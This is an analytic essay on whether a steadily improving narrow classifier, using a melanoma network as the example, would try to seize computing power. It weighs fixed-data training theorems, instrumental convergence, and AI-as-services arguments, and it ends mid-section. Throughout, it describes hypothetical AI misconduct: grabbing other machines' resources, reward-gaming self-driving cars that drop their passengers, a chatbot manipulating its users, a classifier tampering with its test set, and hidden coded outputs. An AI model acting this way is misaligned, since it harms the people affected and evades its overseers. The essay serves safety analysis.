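# Would a narrow classifier that keeps improving try to seize computing power?

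## What the question asks

A classifier is a computer system that takes an input and outputs a category, or a probability for each category. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are the programs that sort photographs of moles into cancerous and harmless. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, have asked what would happen if a classifier kept improving. They ask whether it would just become very good at sorting moles, for example, or would at some point start doing things nobody asked it to do, such as taking over other people's servers for their computing power.

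Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, described a simple version of the case in a LessWrong forum post on 6 February 2020. A neural network is trained on pictures of melanoma, a serious skin cancer, and its only role is to take a picture and output a probability of melanoma. Armstrong asked whether this system could threaten humanity's existence if it became "superintelligent". He left the question open, but suspected that the system would end up manipulating people.

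"Superintelligent" is an odd word for a classifier, because the best a classifier can do is give the right number every time. Knowing how a classifier improves helps clarify what the word could mean here.

### How a classifier learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in the picture as numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. The weights are set during training, not written by hand. Convolutional networks are a common kind for skin images. DermNet's *Artificial intelligence* explains that some of their layers are filters that extract patterns from the picture, and that a last stage uses those patterns to tell one class of lesion from another.

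Training requires examples with known answers. A well-known set comes from a 2020 contest on the website Kaggle, which supplied 33,126 training images of skin lesions, plus 25,331 from earlier contests, according to *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023). Fewer than a tenth of these images show melanoma. Contestants had to predict the probability that the lesion in each new image was malignant.

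An invented example shows what happens to a single image. Say that it does show a melanoma, so its label y is 1, and that the network gives it a probability p of only 0.20. The loss is the number that measures how wrong the output is, and for classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

With y = 1, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. An answer of 0.90 would have given a loss of 0.11. For a harmless mole, where y = 0, the answer 0.20 would have given a loss of 0.22.

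A network reduced to its last step computes a score z = wx + b and turns it into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Here x = 2 is the strength of some pattern in the image (a ragged border, perhaps), w = 0.5 is the weight on that pattern, and b = −2.386 is a constant. That gives z = −1.386 and p = 0.20, as above. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when w changes, and for this loss it equals (p − y)x = (0.20 − 1) × 2 = −1.6. The minus sign means a larger w would lower the loss. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.16 to 0.66. If b stays the same, the same image now gets a probability of about 0.26 and a loss of about 1.36. Training a real network adjusts millions of weights at once in this way, repeatedly, for thousands of images.

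Deployment is the use of the finished network. A clinic feeds in a new picture, and the network runs the same arithmetic with its weights frozen and outputs a number. Nothing computes a loss, because nobody knows the right answer yet. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes this in general terms. The training process selects for the training objective, but once training ends, the system's output no longer depends on that objective and instead depends on the learned algorithm, meaning the computation the network carries out.

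### What "keeps improving" can mean

At least four different processes go by this name, and people who have different ones in mind will misunderstand each other when they discuss the melanoma case.

The simplest way for the classifier to keep improving is more training on the same data. Engineers run more passes over the contest images, or train a larger network on them. The defining feature of this fixed-data training is that the network's outputs don't change the images. The loss can only fall so far, because some photographs don't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis.

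Medical software can also keep learning after release from the data its use produces. Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer that describes in advance which changes it plans and how it will test them doesn't need a new submission for each one. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software for this kind of updating. The software logs every input and output, along with what the clinician did. If performance falls below a set limit, the model goes back to running silently, and if that doesn't fix the problem, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

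With this kind of retraining, the system's outputs can affect its later examples. A doctor who trusts a low score may skip the biopsy, and that mole then never gets a reliable label. The effect is stronger if the model labels its own training data. *Medical machine learning operations* warns that this can lead to "model collapse", in which models that learn from other models' output perform worse. *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* reports a trial in which a model that outlines the spinal cord was retrained on its own labels, with no human corrections. It then underestimated the average cross-sectional area of healthy people's cords on all six types of scan, and its measurements varied more between types. That is one experiment on a different organ, but it should weaken the assumption that a system left to learn from itself will improve.

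A classifier can also improve through an outer loop, a process around training that changes settings, data or model versions according to results over many runs. The settings that engineers fix before training, such as the step size in the example, are called hyperparameters. *Artificial Intelligence in Ocular Oncology* recommends tuning them on a separate "validation" set of images and keeping a third set untouched for the final test. Golkarieh, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-supervised GAN with hybrid regularization and evolutionary hyperparameter tuning*, automated the tuning of a melanoma classifier with an "artificial bee colony", a search that tries many candidate settings and uses the results to guide which to try next. On one public set of skin images, their classifier reached 92.8% on the F-measure, a score that penalizes both missed cancers and false alarms.

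By 2026 the outer loop could be an AI agent, a system that chooses actions for their expected effects on its surroundings. In *Why Solve It Twice?*, Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026) had a language model write and rewrite the training code for 22 Kaggle contests, including the melanoma contest. The agent tries three quite different approaches, takes the one with the best validation score, and refines it for up to 20 rounds, undoing any change that makes the score worse. It earned medals in 17 of the 22 contests. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave their agent up to 100 scored attempts at each contest and got medals in 16. The resulting classifier is as narrow as ever, but the agent that built it reads and edits files and runs commands on a computer.

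Finally, a system may change its own code. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" of 2003, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a workable version wasn't possible until strong language-model agents arrived. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests. Their coding agent edits its own code to produce new versions, and they test each one on a programming benchmark. Every version that can still edit code joins an archive, from which a fixed procedure picks the versions to modify next. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model did not change, and the agent could not edit the selection procedure. Others have since loosened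 some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions systems that can edit their own procedure for making edits, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilds its tools while it works.

This last kind of improvement does not carry over easily to a mole classifier. Rewriting your own code is a programming task, so a coding agent that gets better at its job also gets better at improving itself. The design by Zhang and colleagues relies on this. A classifier does not learn to write Python by getting better at recognizing melanoma. Somebody would have to add that ability, and the system would then no longer be just a classifier.

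### What seizing a server would take

Taking over a server to classify better would be an instrumental strategy, something a system does because it helps achieve another goal. Several things must already be in place before a classifier could do this.

One thing a system would need to seize computing power is a way to act on other machines. The melanoma network only outputs a number between 0 and 1, which another program displays on a screen. The number may influence a doctor, but the network cannot log in to anything. Luisa Rodriguez recounts how hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI's own, in 2026, but those agents acted on computers as part of their work.

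There must also be some criterion that extra computing power would improve. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of multiplications each time it is used, so a thousand more servers would produce the same answer, perhaps a little sooner. Extra computing power helps in training, where it allows more passes and larger networks, and in an outer loop, where it allows more attempts. Kim and colleagues' agent had 12 hours and one graphics processor per contest, and more of either would plausibly have helped. So if a stolen server would improve anything, it would improve the process that builds the classifier much more than the classifier used in the clinic.

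And something has to single out this strategy from all the other things the system could do. That can happen in two ways.

On the planned route, the system works out that a strategy would help and chooses it. This requires a world-model, an internal representation that predicts what follows from different actions or events, and that model must include computers and their uses. On the selected route, training or an outer loop keeps variants that happen to follow the strategy, though they contain no plan to do so. For example, an outer loop could generate training scripts on a badly secured university network and keep whichever scripts score best. One script has a bug in how it assigns jobs, which spreads its work onto another department's machines. It gets more training done, so it scores higher and is kept, and later scripts inherit the bug. The other department loses its machines even though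 no part of the system represents what a server is.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to make a similar distinction. Plants follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, without trying to achieve anything, while humans can pursue goals in ways that have not been through natural selection.

How much intelligence matters depends on the route. To plan a takeover of servers, a system must understand a good deal about the world, so the word "superintelligent" matters for that route. Selection requires only variation, a channel and a score that rewards the result, so a rather stupid system could meet those conditions. Armstrong's suspicion about manipulation rests largely on selection.

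### Narrow in what respect

Armstrong's classifier sounds narrow, but it could be narrow in its task, training data, output channel or internal knowledge without being narrow in all four.

A network trained only on the contest images is narrow in all of these senses. Many image classifiers, though, start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so their data is broader than their task. That breadth may not help much. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* compared networks on the melanoma contest and found only a weak correlation (0.44) between their performance on ImageNet and on the skin images. Networks that did better on ImageNet did almost no better on the contest's own measure, though the trend was stronger for plain accuracy.

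Breadth within medicine did help. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes PanDerm, a network trained on more than two million skin images from 11 institutions, ranging from whole-body photographs to microscope slides. It often beat existing models with only a tenth of the labelled images. PanDerm can be used for a single yes-or-no melanoma diagnosis, with an output as narrow as the contest network's. After some further fitting, it could also pick out which melanomas were likely to spread, scoring 0.964 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network that gives a yes-or-no answer can therefore have learned far more than the question requires, although everything PanDerm learned was about skin. Language models are also classifiers in form, since they classify which word comes next, but they learn from text on nearly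 every subject, including computer security.

A system's output channels are an equally unreliable guide to how narrow it is. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses the proposal to confine AI to jobs such as classification and let humans take all the actions. It points out that a route planner like Google Maps only displays routes, yet drivers follow them and the traffic changes. Even a single number can have wide effects if enough people act on it. Kim and colleagues' agent, by contrast, has a narrow task but a wide range of outputs. In any one contest it only has to raise a single score, but it may write any Python code to do so.

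### Three answers

One view is that learning from fixed data gives a system no reason to act on the world, however accurate it becomes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote similarly that an AI built as a tool "has no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind". Another view is that strong enough thinking needs goals and goals need resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AIs therefore tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. A third view, developed by Hubinger and colleagues, is that the answer depends on which algorithm training has produced, which can't be settled from the task or the accuracy alone. It especially matters whether the algorithm is a learned optimizer, meaning one that itself searches among options for those that score well on some criterion.

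## The view that learning from fixed data gives no reason to act on the world

People who think that a classifier has no reason to act on the world, however accurate it becomes, base their argument mostly on how training on fixed data works. When the network in the worked example gave a melanoma a probability of only 0.20, the gradient was (p − y)x, which depends only on the network's answer (p), the correct label (y) and the strength of a pattern in the picture (x). If that answer had also somehow led the hospital to get new servers, gradient descent would have changed the weight by the same amount.

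Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) turned this view into a theorem in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*. They asked which machine learning methods suffer from the alignment problem, the gap between the goal designers give a system and what the designers want from it. They concluded that most methods then in use don't, and that the exceptions are worth worrying about.

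### Learning from data and learning from experience

In learning from data, the learner looks for a function h that turns an input x, such as a photograph, into an answer h(x). The examples, each with its correct label y, come from a distribution D that the learner doesn't know. The aim is to

minimize over h: E[ℓ(x, y, h(x))], with (x, y) drawn from D,

where ℓ is the loss on one example and E means the average. Training a melanoma classifier fits this description, and so does training a language model to guess a hidden word.

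Learning from experience is better known as reinforcement learning. Here the learner looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing an action a from what it observes. The world passes through states s, the policy acts in each of them, and a reward function R scores the whole sequence. The aim is to

maximize over π: E[R(s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T)], with the sequence drawn from P_π.

P has the subscript π because the probability of a sequence depends on the policy. It is the product of three probabilities at every step: that of the next state given all earlier states and actions, that of the observation in that state, and that of π picking the action. Earlier actions therefore affect which states come later, so a policy can get more reward by steering the world toward high-reward states. D has no such subscript because the data don't depend on the classifier. No answer makes the next photograph easier,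 so a classifier can lower its loss only by answering better.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that learning from data is a degenerate case of reinforcement learning. The observation is the photograph, the state is the photograph with its label, the action is the answer, and the reward is minus the average loss. With these definitions, the two formulas are the same, provided that the next example comes from D whatever the last answer was.

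### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

The theorem also needs a definition of harm. The paper uses a "verifier", a function that takes a sequence of states and outputs 1 if the sequence is acceptable to humans and 0 if it is a catastrophe. On the usual understanding of alignment, as the paper reconstructs it, a reward function is safe only if every policy that maximizes it leads to acceptable sequences. The paper rejects this definition as far too strict. Self-driving cars might work exactly as designed and still put professional drivers out of work, which could cause social unrest. The strict definition would count that as a failure of AI alignment, and the same reasoning would rule out the combustion engine.

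So they call misalignment "strategic" only if the learner changes the distribution of world states while optimizing its reward. They call it "agnostic" if the world doesn't change during optimization and the trouble comes later, as a side effect. Their example of the agnostic kind is Netflix's recommendation system, which learned viewers' preferences from data before its launch, while binge viewing became a habit only afterward.

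To make this precise, they introduce a buffered environment, a stand-in for the world such as a simulator or a stored dataset. It has the same observations and actions as the real world but its own set of states. A learner counts as non-strategic if it learns inside the buffer and its final policy produces acceptable sequences there with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small tolerance δ. They class any harm the policy then does outside the buffer as a butterfly effect or malicious use.

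### The theorem, step by step

Theorem 1 is that learning from data is non-strategic. The 33,126 images of the Kaggle contest are enough to follow the proof.

The buffer is the training set. Each step draws one image uniformly at random from its 33,126 images, and the state is that image together with its label. The classifier h sees the image and gives its answer. The reward is minus the loss, so the policy with the highest average reward is the classifier with the lowest average loss, and learning in this buffer is the same as ordinary training.

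Replacing h with any other classifier changes the answers and the rewards. The chance of drawing each image stays at 1/33,126, because the draw doesn't depend on the classifier's previous answers. The verifier's only inputs are images and labels, so its result is the same for both classifiers. If the dataset was acceptable to begin with, it remains acceptable under every classifier that training could produce.

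The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows mostly from the definitions. A classifier that gave every melanoma 0.01 and every harmless mole 0.99 would kill people in a clinic, yet it would pass as easily as a perfect one, because the verifier's input doesn't include its answers. A network whose outputs hid a coded message to an accomplice would pass too. According to the paper, nothing is lost by giving the verifier only states. That is true in ordinary reinforcement learning, where each action can be written into the next state. But if the classifier's answers were written into the states here, changing the classifier would change the states, and the proof would fail.

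The proof also assumes that the data are drawn independently of the classifier's answers. That holds for a fixed contest dataset, but not for data from a clinic whose decisions shape next year's training images.

The definition of "non-strategic" doesn't cover harm after deployment. The paper acknowledges that a self-driving car built purely from data could still cause the unrest in its example. This omission matters a good deal for Armstrong's worry about manipulation, but less for seizing servers, which is hard to do as an unplanned side effect of printing a number.

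The bigger limitation, for a system that keeps improving, is that the theorem holds for every h and so can't distinguish one learned algorithm from another. It concerns what training selects for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction about incentives to gain power. A mathematical model may show that an action would serve a goal, but whether a learned system recognizes this and acts on it is a separate empirical question. The same caution applies when the model shows no incentive. Two networks that give identical answers on all 33,126 images have identical losses, even if one of them also contains a plan that never affects those answers.

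### Could a dangerous network turn up by accident?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe a design called Scientist AI, whose core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It is far broader than a mole classifier, and they intend it for forecasting and scientific work.

On this view, the predictor's training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in the training depends on what the predictions cause after release. The dataset is fixed, the effects of the predictor's answers must not enter the current training run, and engineers must not choose between saved versions based on how each performed after deployment. The predictor can still forecast what its answers would cause, since forecasting an effect doesn't require favoring it.

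The system also has a filter, which withholds an answer if the predictor itself rates the harm from releasing it as too likely. A dangerous predictor is one that would cause some specified harm with more than a set probability even behind this filter. The paper's main result limits the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, such as a long run of false assurances that the steps of a plan are safe. Few random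 predictors would make such a pattern of errors, and consequence-invariant training contains no signal that leads toward it.

One objection is that training might produce a learned optimizer with goals that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a learned optimizer would need the same coordinated errors to do harm, so the bound already covers it. Their reply depends on the assumption that C is small, which they argue for but don't prove. If goal-directed networks happened to predict well, training could favor them without any signal from the consequences of their predictions.

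They also concede that fixed data aren't enough by themselves. A language model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, because people with those drives wrote the text. They propose marking most text as a record that somebody claimed something, so that the predictor learns to explain the claim instead of repeating it. The melanoma network doesn't have this problem, because photographs of moles don't express drives.

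### Whether a classifier could have goals

Some philosophers reach the same view by asking what it takes to be an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from an account by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Roughly, a system acts if it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state tracks something in its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets it, which is awkward for the account. Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and training links that pattern to the answer "panda".

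Butlin thinks AlexNet is plainly not an agent, and so adds a condition. The learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that the system comes to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, meets this condition. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

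R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a game has one move that earns 1 point and ends the game, and another that earns nothing but leads to a position where a further move earns 10 points and ends it. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity each update corrects the whole error. The first time the system wins the 10 points, its estimate for that last move rises to 10. The next time it makes the move that leads there, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for that earlier move rises to 9, higher than for the move that earns 1 point, even though the earlier move earns nothing itself. Nothing like this can happen in AlexNet, because each update compares one answer with one correct label and no answer affects which picture comes next.

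One objection is that engineers could use supervised learning, which is training on inputs with known correct outputs, to make a network copy everything a reinforcement learner does. The copy would behave like an agent. Butlin replies that it still wouldn't be one, because agency depends on history, and the process that shaped the copy was not sensitive to the effects of the copy's outputs. That may be right about the word "agent", but a faithful copy of a program that steals servers would steal servers too. The mole classifier is protected from this by its labels, which teach it to recognize melanoma and include no examples of break-ins.

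Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, focus on desire instead of learning, using a model that goes back to David Hume, in which action requires both beliefs and desires. Improving a system's beliefs doesn't give it a desire, just as improving a map doesn't supply a destination. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. On their account, it desires to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, and from this it can derive narrower desires, such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3. It has no desire to win chess matches in general. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play.

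Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behavior in many different situations. They argue that a system can get new desires only from its existing ones or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection, and that unproductive desires can't generate more productive ones. By this argument, AlphaZero can't turn itself into a general agent, however good it gets at chess.

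But a system might have a broad desire from the start that nobody notices until it becomes more intelligent. Jebari and Lundborg imagine an "Iron Ore AI" that desires to produce pig iron. It looks like a specialized machine until it learns that there is ore under people's homes and starts planning to remove them. They agree that building it would be reckless, but doubt that anyone would do so by mistake. In their view, people read broad aims into machines that have narrow instructions. A Roomba, for instance, follows rules such as changing direction when it bumps into something, and has no desire for a clean room.

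So a lot depends on knowing which desire a system has. Jebari and Lundborg attribute a desire to a machine when doing so helps predict its behavior, but two desires can predict the same behavior in every situation so far. "Give the right label for pictures like these" and "make the recorded error as low as possible by any means" fit a melanoma network's training record equally well. The narrow reading is far more plausible for a network that knows nothing about computers, but the belief-desire model doesn't establish it. Their argument also allows that outside influences could give a system broad desires, and training is an outside influence. They accept that natural selection gave animals such desires, but reply that selection is slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it. Researchers do guide it in an outer loop like the one around Zhang and colleagues' coding agent.

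### Advanced AI as many bounded services

Even a system with goals might have no use for other people's servers if its goals are limited enough. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform a limited task, including some that develop new services. Translation is the main example. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent wouldn't extend that goal.

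Drexler adds that strong optimization can make a system narrower. A competitive race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Likewise, training that penalizes computation will tend to remove any modeling and planning that the task doesn't need.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, put the classic objection to Drexler in about 1990. He argued that a system with even a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible game of chess, could serve that goal by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answers that gathering resources helps with goals that extend indefinitely into the future, but is a waste of effort for a task that will soon be over.

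That is convincing for a network that classifies one picture and stops, but less so for the process that builds the network. Kim and colleagues' agent had a 12-hour limit, and a second processor seized in the first hour could have saved more time than it took to seize, so a time limit alone doesn't remove the incentive. Drexler's argument also assumes that the objective penalizes using resources and having unintended effects on people, which he calls natural conditions for AI services. Neither the cross-entropy loss nor a validation score includes such penalties. Customers do pay for computing, but a system that stole a server would not, so the objective itself would have to penalize resource use.

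Drexler acknowledges that several of the services working together might develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended, and he calls for more research on how to avoid this. He also imagines a reinforcement learning system with full internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

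### When a data-trained product goes on learning in the world

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a similar warning about systems that start out as harmless as any classifier. In their example, a company trains a product on data until it is good enough to release, then improves it by reinforcement learning as real people use it. This was already possible in 2020 without any scientific advance.

In one of their examples, a fleet of self-driving cars is rewarded for avoiding accidents, keeping up with the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, and the empty cars lock their doors and drive off along the highway at exactly the legal speed. This earns a nearly perfect score because the reward didn't include carrying people. In another example, a chatbot trained on web text is released to hundreds of millions of users and rewarded for making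 them happy. It learns that less intelligent people tend to be happier, and its conversations slowly make users less intelligent, which might go unnoticed for a generation.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer a check for reinforcement learning inside a simulator. People watch a number of randomly chosen runs, and if they find all of them acceptable, the policy probably goes wrong only rarely. To be 95% confident that it fails in no more than 1% of runs, they need to watch ln(1/0.05)/0.01, or about 300. This assumes that a person can recognize a bad outcome by watching it. People would spot the empty cars, but they could easily miss the chatbot's effect, since the simulator might not explicitly track anyone's intelligence. In the real world, the check fails because the test runs could themselves be dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore regard real-world reinforcement learning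 as categorically unsafe. A melanoma network could fall into this category too, if its makers released it and then began rewarding it for how often doctors took its advice.

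## The view that strong enough thinking needs goals, and goals need resources

Even a harmless task can call for enormous resources. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and turns the Earth into supercomputers to speed up the search. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes the example from a standard AI textbook. The worry behind it is older than the field of AI safety. Minsky was already warning in 1983 about programs designed to make themselves more and more powerful, as Muehlhauser records in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*.

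According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians then confirmed it with several proof-checkers. The proof didn't take a planet's worth of computers. But Minsky's point was about a machine that has one goal and picks its own means. Such a machine might keep acquiring computers even after finishing a proof, because there is always a tiny chance that all the checkers share a bug, and more computers could run more checks.

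Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a highly capable AI system, whatever its goals, will tend to preserve itself, keep its goals as they are and gather resources, because all of these help it reach its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro had spoken of "basic drives", but Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading. People file their tax returns because not filing would get in the way of most other things they want, not because they have a drive to file.

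Bostrom pairs this with another thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on one island. If that is right, we can't expect a machine to drop a silly goal just because it becomes clever enough to see that the goal is silly.

Both theses are about agents that already have final goals, which is exactly what people dispute about a classifier.

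### A formal version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into theorems. Their model universe consists of n regions, each with a state s. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region. Some actions use up resources and some produce them. The agent values the final state of the universe by adding up a value for each region,

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and it follows whichever possible strategy gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's value is the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones, like building solar panels that repay the energy it took to make them.

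Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and let u be the best total it can reach elsewhere without that region's resources. If a cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a strategy that scores more than u elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. If the agent cares a little about the region, and this concern can change the total by at most Δ, it still takes the resources whenever they are enough for a strategy that scores more than u + Δ.

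The paper's example is a universe made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it for good and yields one unit of energy, which can turn one 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values a region of four 0s and that people live in a neighboring region of four bits. If the agent leaves the people alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, for a total of 2. If it burns the people's bits, it can flip all four of its own, for a total of 4, so it burns them. A concern for the people worth at most 1 point wouldn't change this, because 4 is still more than 2 + 1. The theorem stops applying only when the concern can be worth 2 points or more.

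The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The results depend mostly on the assumptions that the agent has a utility function over states of the world, always finds the best strategy (which means it is more or less omniscient), and stands outside the universe it acts on.

Because of the last two assumptions, this formal version of the argument doesn't directly cover a system that takes over servers in order to think better. An agent that already knows the best strategy has no use for a faster computer to think with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list computing power among the things that perhaps only agents with limited abilities would have reason to seek, and they say their model isn't suited to such agents. They do suggest a crude workaround, in which the agent can act only once every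 hundred turns until it gets the right resources.

The assumption about utility is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorems to the melanoma network, which has no U, only a loss that is computed only during training. Before the theorems could apply, someone would have to show that a system needs goals just to answer well.

### Does answering questions already take a goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, tried to show this in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). The post replies to people who propose an "Oracle AI", a superintelligence that only answers questions. They say such a system wouldn't need any goals.

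Yudkowsky starts from how rare good answers are. Almost any random arrangement of a computer's memory produces garbage, so a system with superb answers must have one of the very few arrangements that work. The same is true of the melanoma network, since nearly all possible settings of its weights give useless probabilities. But gradient descent found the useful settings during training, and the resulting network doesn't have to search for anything itself.

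The next premise is that hitting the target requires decisions about how to think. The system has to plan what to learn, work out what matters in its input, and choose among possible answers. In Yudkowsky's words, it "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He argues that people overlook this because answering feels effortless. If someone asks you the time and you say 7:30, you don't notice wanting anything, even though you used a watch you had bought and turned your head to look at it, a skill you learned as a baby.

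The melanoma network makes no such decisions. Engineers chose its images and its number of layers, and it does the same multiplications for an obvious mole as for a difficult one. Engineers could build a classifier that does decide, for example one that spends longer on hard pictures or asks the clinic for a second photograph. That system would have something like a policy for thinking, but with only a couple of options.

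Yudkowsky derives three subgoals from the goal of answering: choosing efficient methods, improving the system's own code and getting the information it needs. Developing a melanoma classifier also involves all of this work, but either people or an outer loop does it. The subgoals describe fairly well the agent that Kim and colleagues built, which tries different methods and rewrites the training code, but they don't describe anything the finished network does.

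The last premise is that a very strong optimization process without our values is dangerous, even if its only goal is to answer questions, because nobody can foresee everything it will do in pursuing that goal. Yudkowsky's example is evolution, which optimized humans only for replication and produced a species that has reshaped much of the Earth's land.

He expects readers to object to the word "goal", and answers that they can quibble about terminology, but that the optimization pressure has to be there. But for a classifier, it matters a lot where that pressure is. If it was all in the training process, the pressure ended when the engineers froze the weights.

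Yudkowsky, though, had in mind a system that can answer almost anything and modify itself a billion times in a row. His argument could be that no system gets that good at answering without choosing how to think. That seems plausible for open-ended questions, where a system can't try everything and has to decide what is worth pursuing. It seems much less plausible for classifying moles, because the photograph limits how accurate the answer can be, and a fixed amount of arithmetic may get close to that limit.

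### Convergent rationality

Perhaps a classifier could start without a goal and acquire one as it improved. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, machine learning researcher Krueger (2019) named the idea that AI systems behave more like agents as they become more capable, and applied it to an ordinary classifier.

Better predictions alone usually can't get a classifier to 100% accuracy. If 5% of the moles with a certain appearance are melanomas and nothing in the picture distinguishes them from the harmless ones, even the best possible classifier gets 5% of these moles wrong. A classifier could still reach 100% by changing the test set to contain only harmless moles and then always answering "harmless". A system that chose its actions for their effect on its accuracy would prefer this. In Krueger's experience, systems that learn by gradient descent don't seem to do it even when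 they have the opportunity. This is one researcher's impression, not an experimental result, but it is what we would expect from the argument from fixed-data training.

A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that, with enough capacity and enough pressure to improve, the classifier would eventually start tampering with the test. Krueger suspects that this is wrong, and compares self-improvement to counting, where you can keep adding 1 forever without reaching infinity. Similarly, a system that keeps improving itself might never cross certain thresholds unless it started beyond them. Krueger adds that random changes combined with evolution-like pressure might push a system over a threshold that it would never cross by improving itself. This is the selected route, and it needs an outer loop or something similar to do the selecting.

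Krueger also remembered a learner that used a resource outside itself, and a commenter identified the case. OpenAI had trained simulated robots using a network with no memory, and its researchers believed that in some cases the robot stored information in the position of its arms. This is an example of a simple system extending its own abilities with no sign of a plan, though the robot had arms and learned from what happened when it moved them.

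Several commenters thought Krueger's conclusion was probably right but the explanation for it was wrong. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expects advanced AI systems to pursue goals because people want things done and goal-directed systems are the only way they know of to get them done. Shah gives Google Maps as an example of a useful system without goals. Steven Byrnes similarly argued that people will build systems that search for ways to achieve things in the real world, because such systems are useful. Byrnes added that some people will build them by mistake, and that it is hard to get everyone on Earth to refrain forever.

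Krueger agreed that deliberate construction is the larger risk but wanted to keep it separate from convergent rationality. The answer for the melanoma network depends on this distinction. If agents appear because people build them, the network remains a classifier until somebody turns it into something else.

Shah also rejected the argument that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies smarter systems must become utility maximizers. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. Shah called it vacuous in this setting. The melanoma network "maximizes utility" if we define utility as 1 whenever it outputs exactly the number it does output, but we can't infer from this whether it would try to seize servers.

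### A predictor that never affects its data

*some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a forum post from April 2022, directly addresses training on fixed data. It uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that considers a large range of actions, including manipulation and hacking, and takes whichever best serves its objective.

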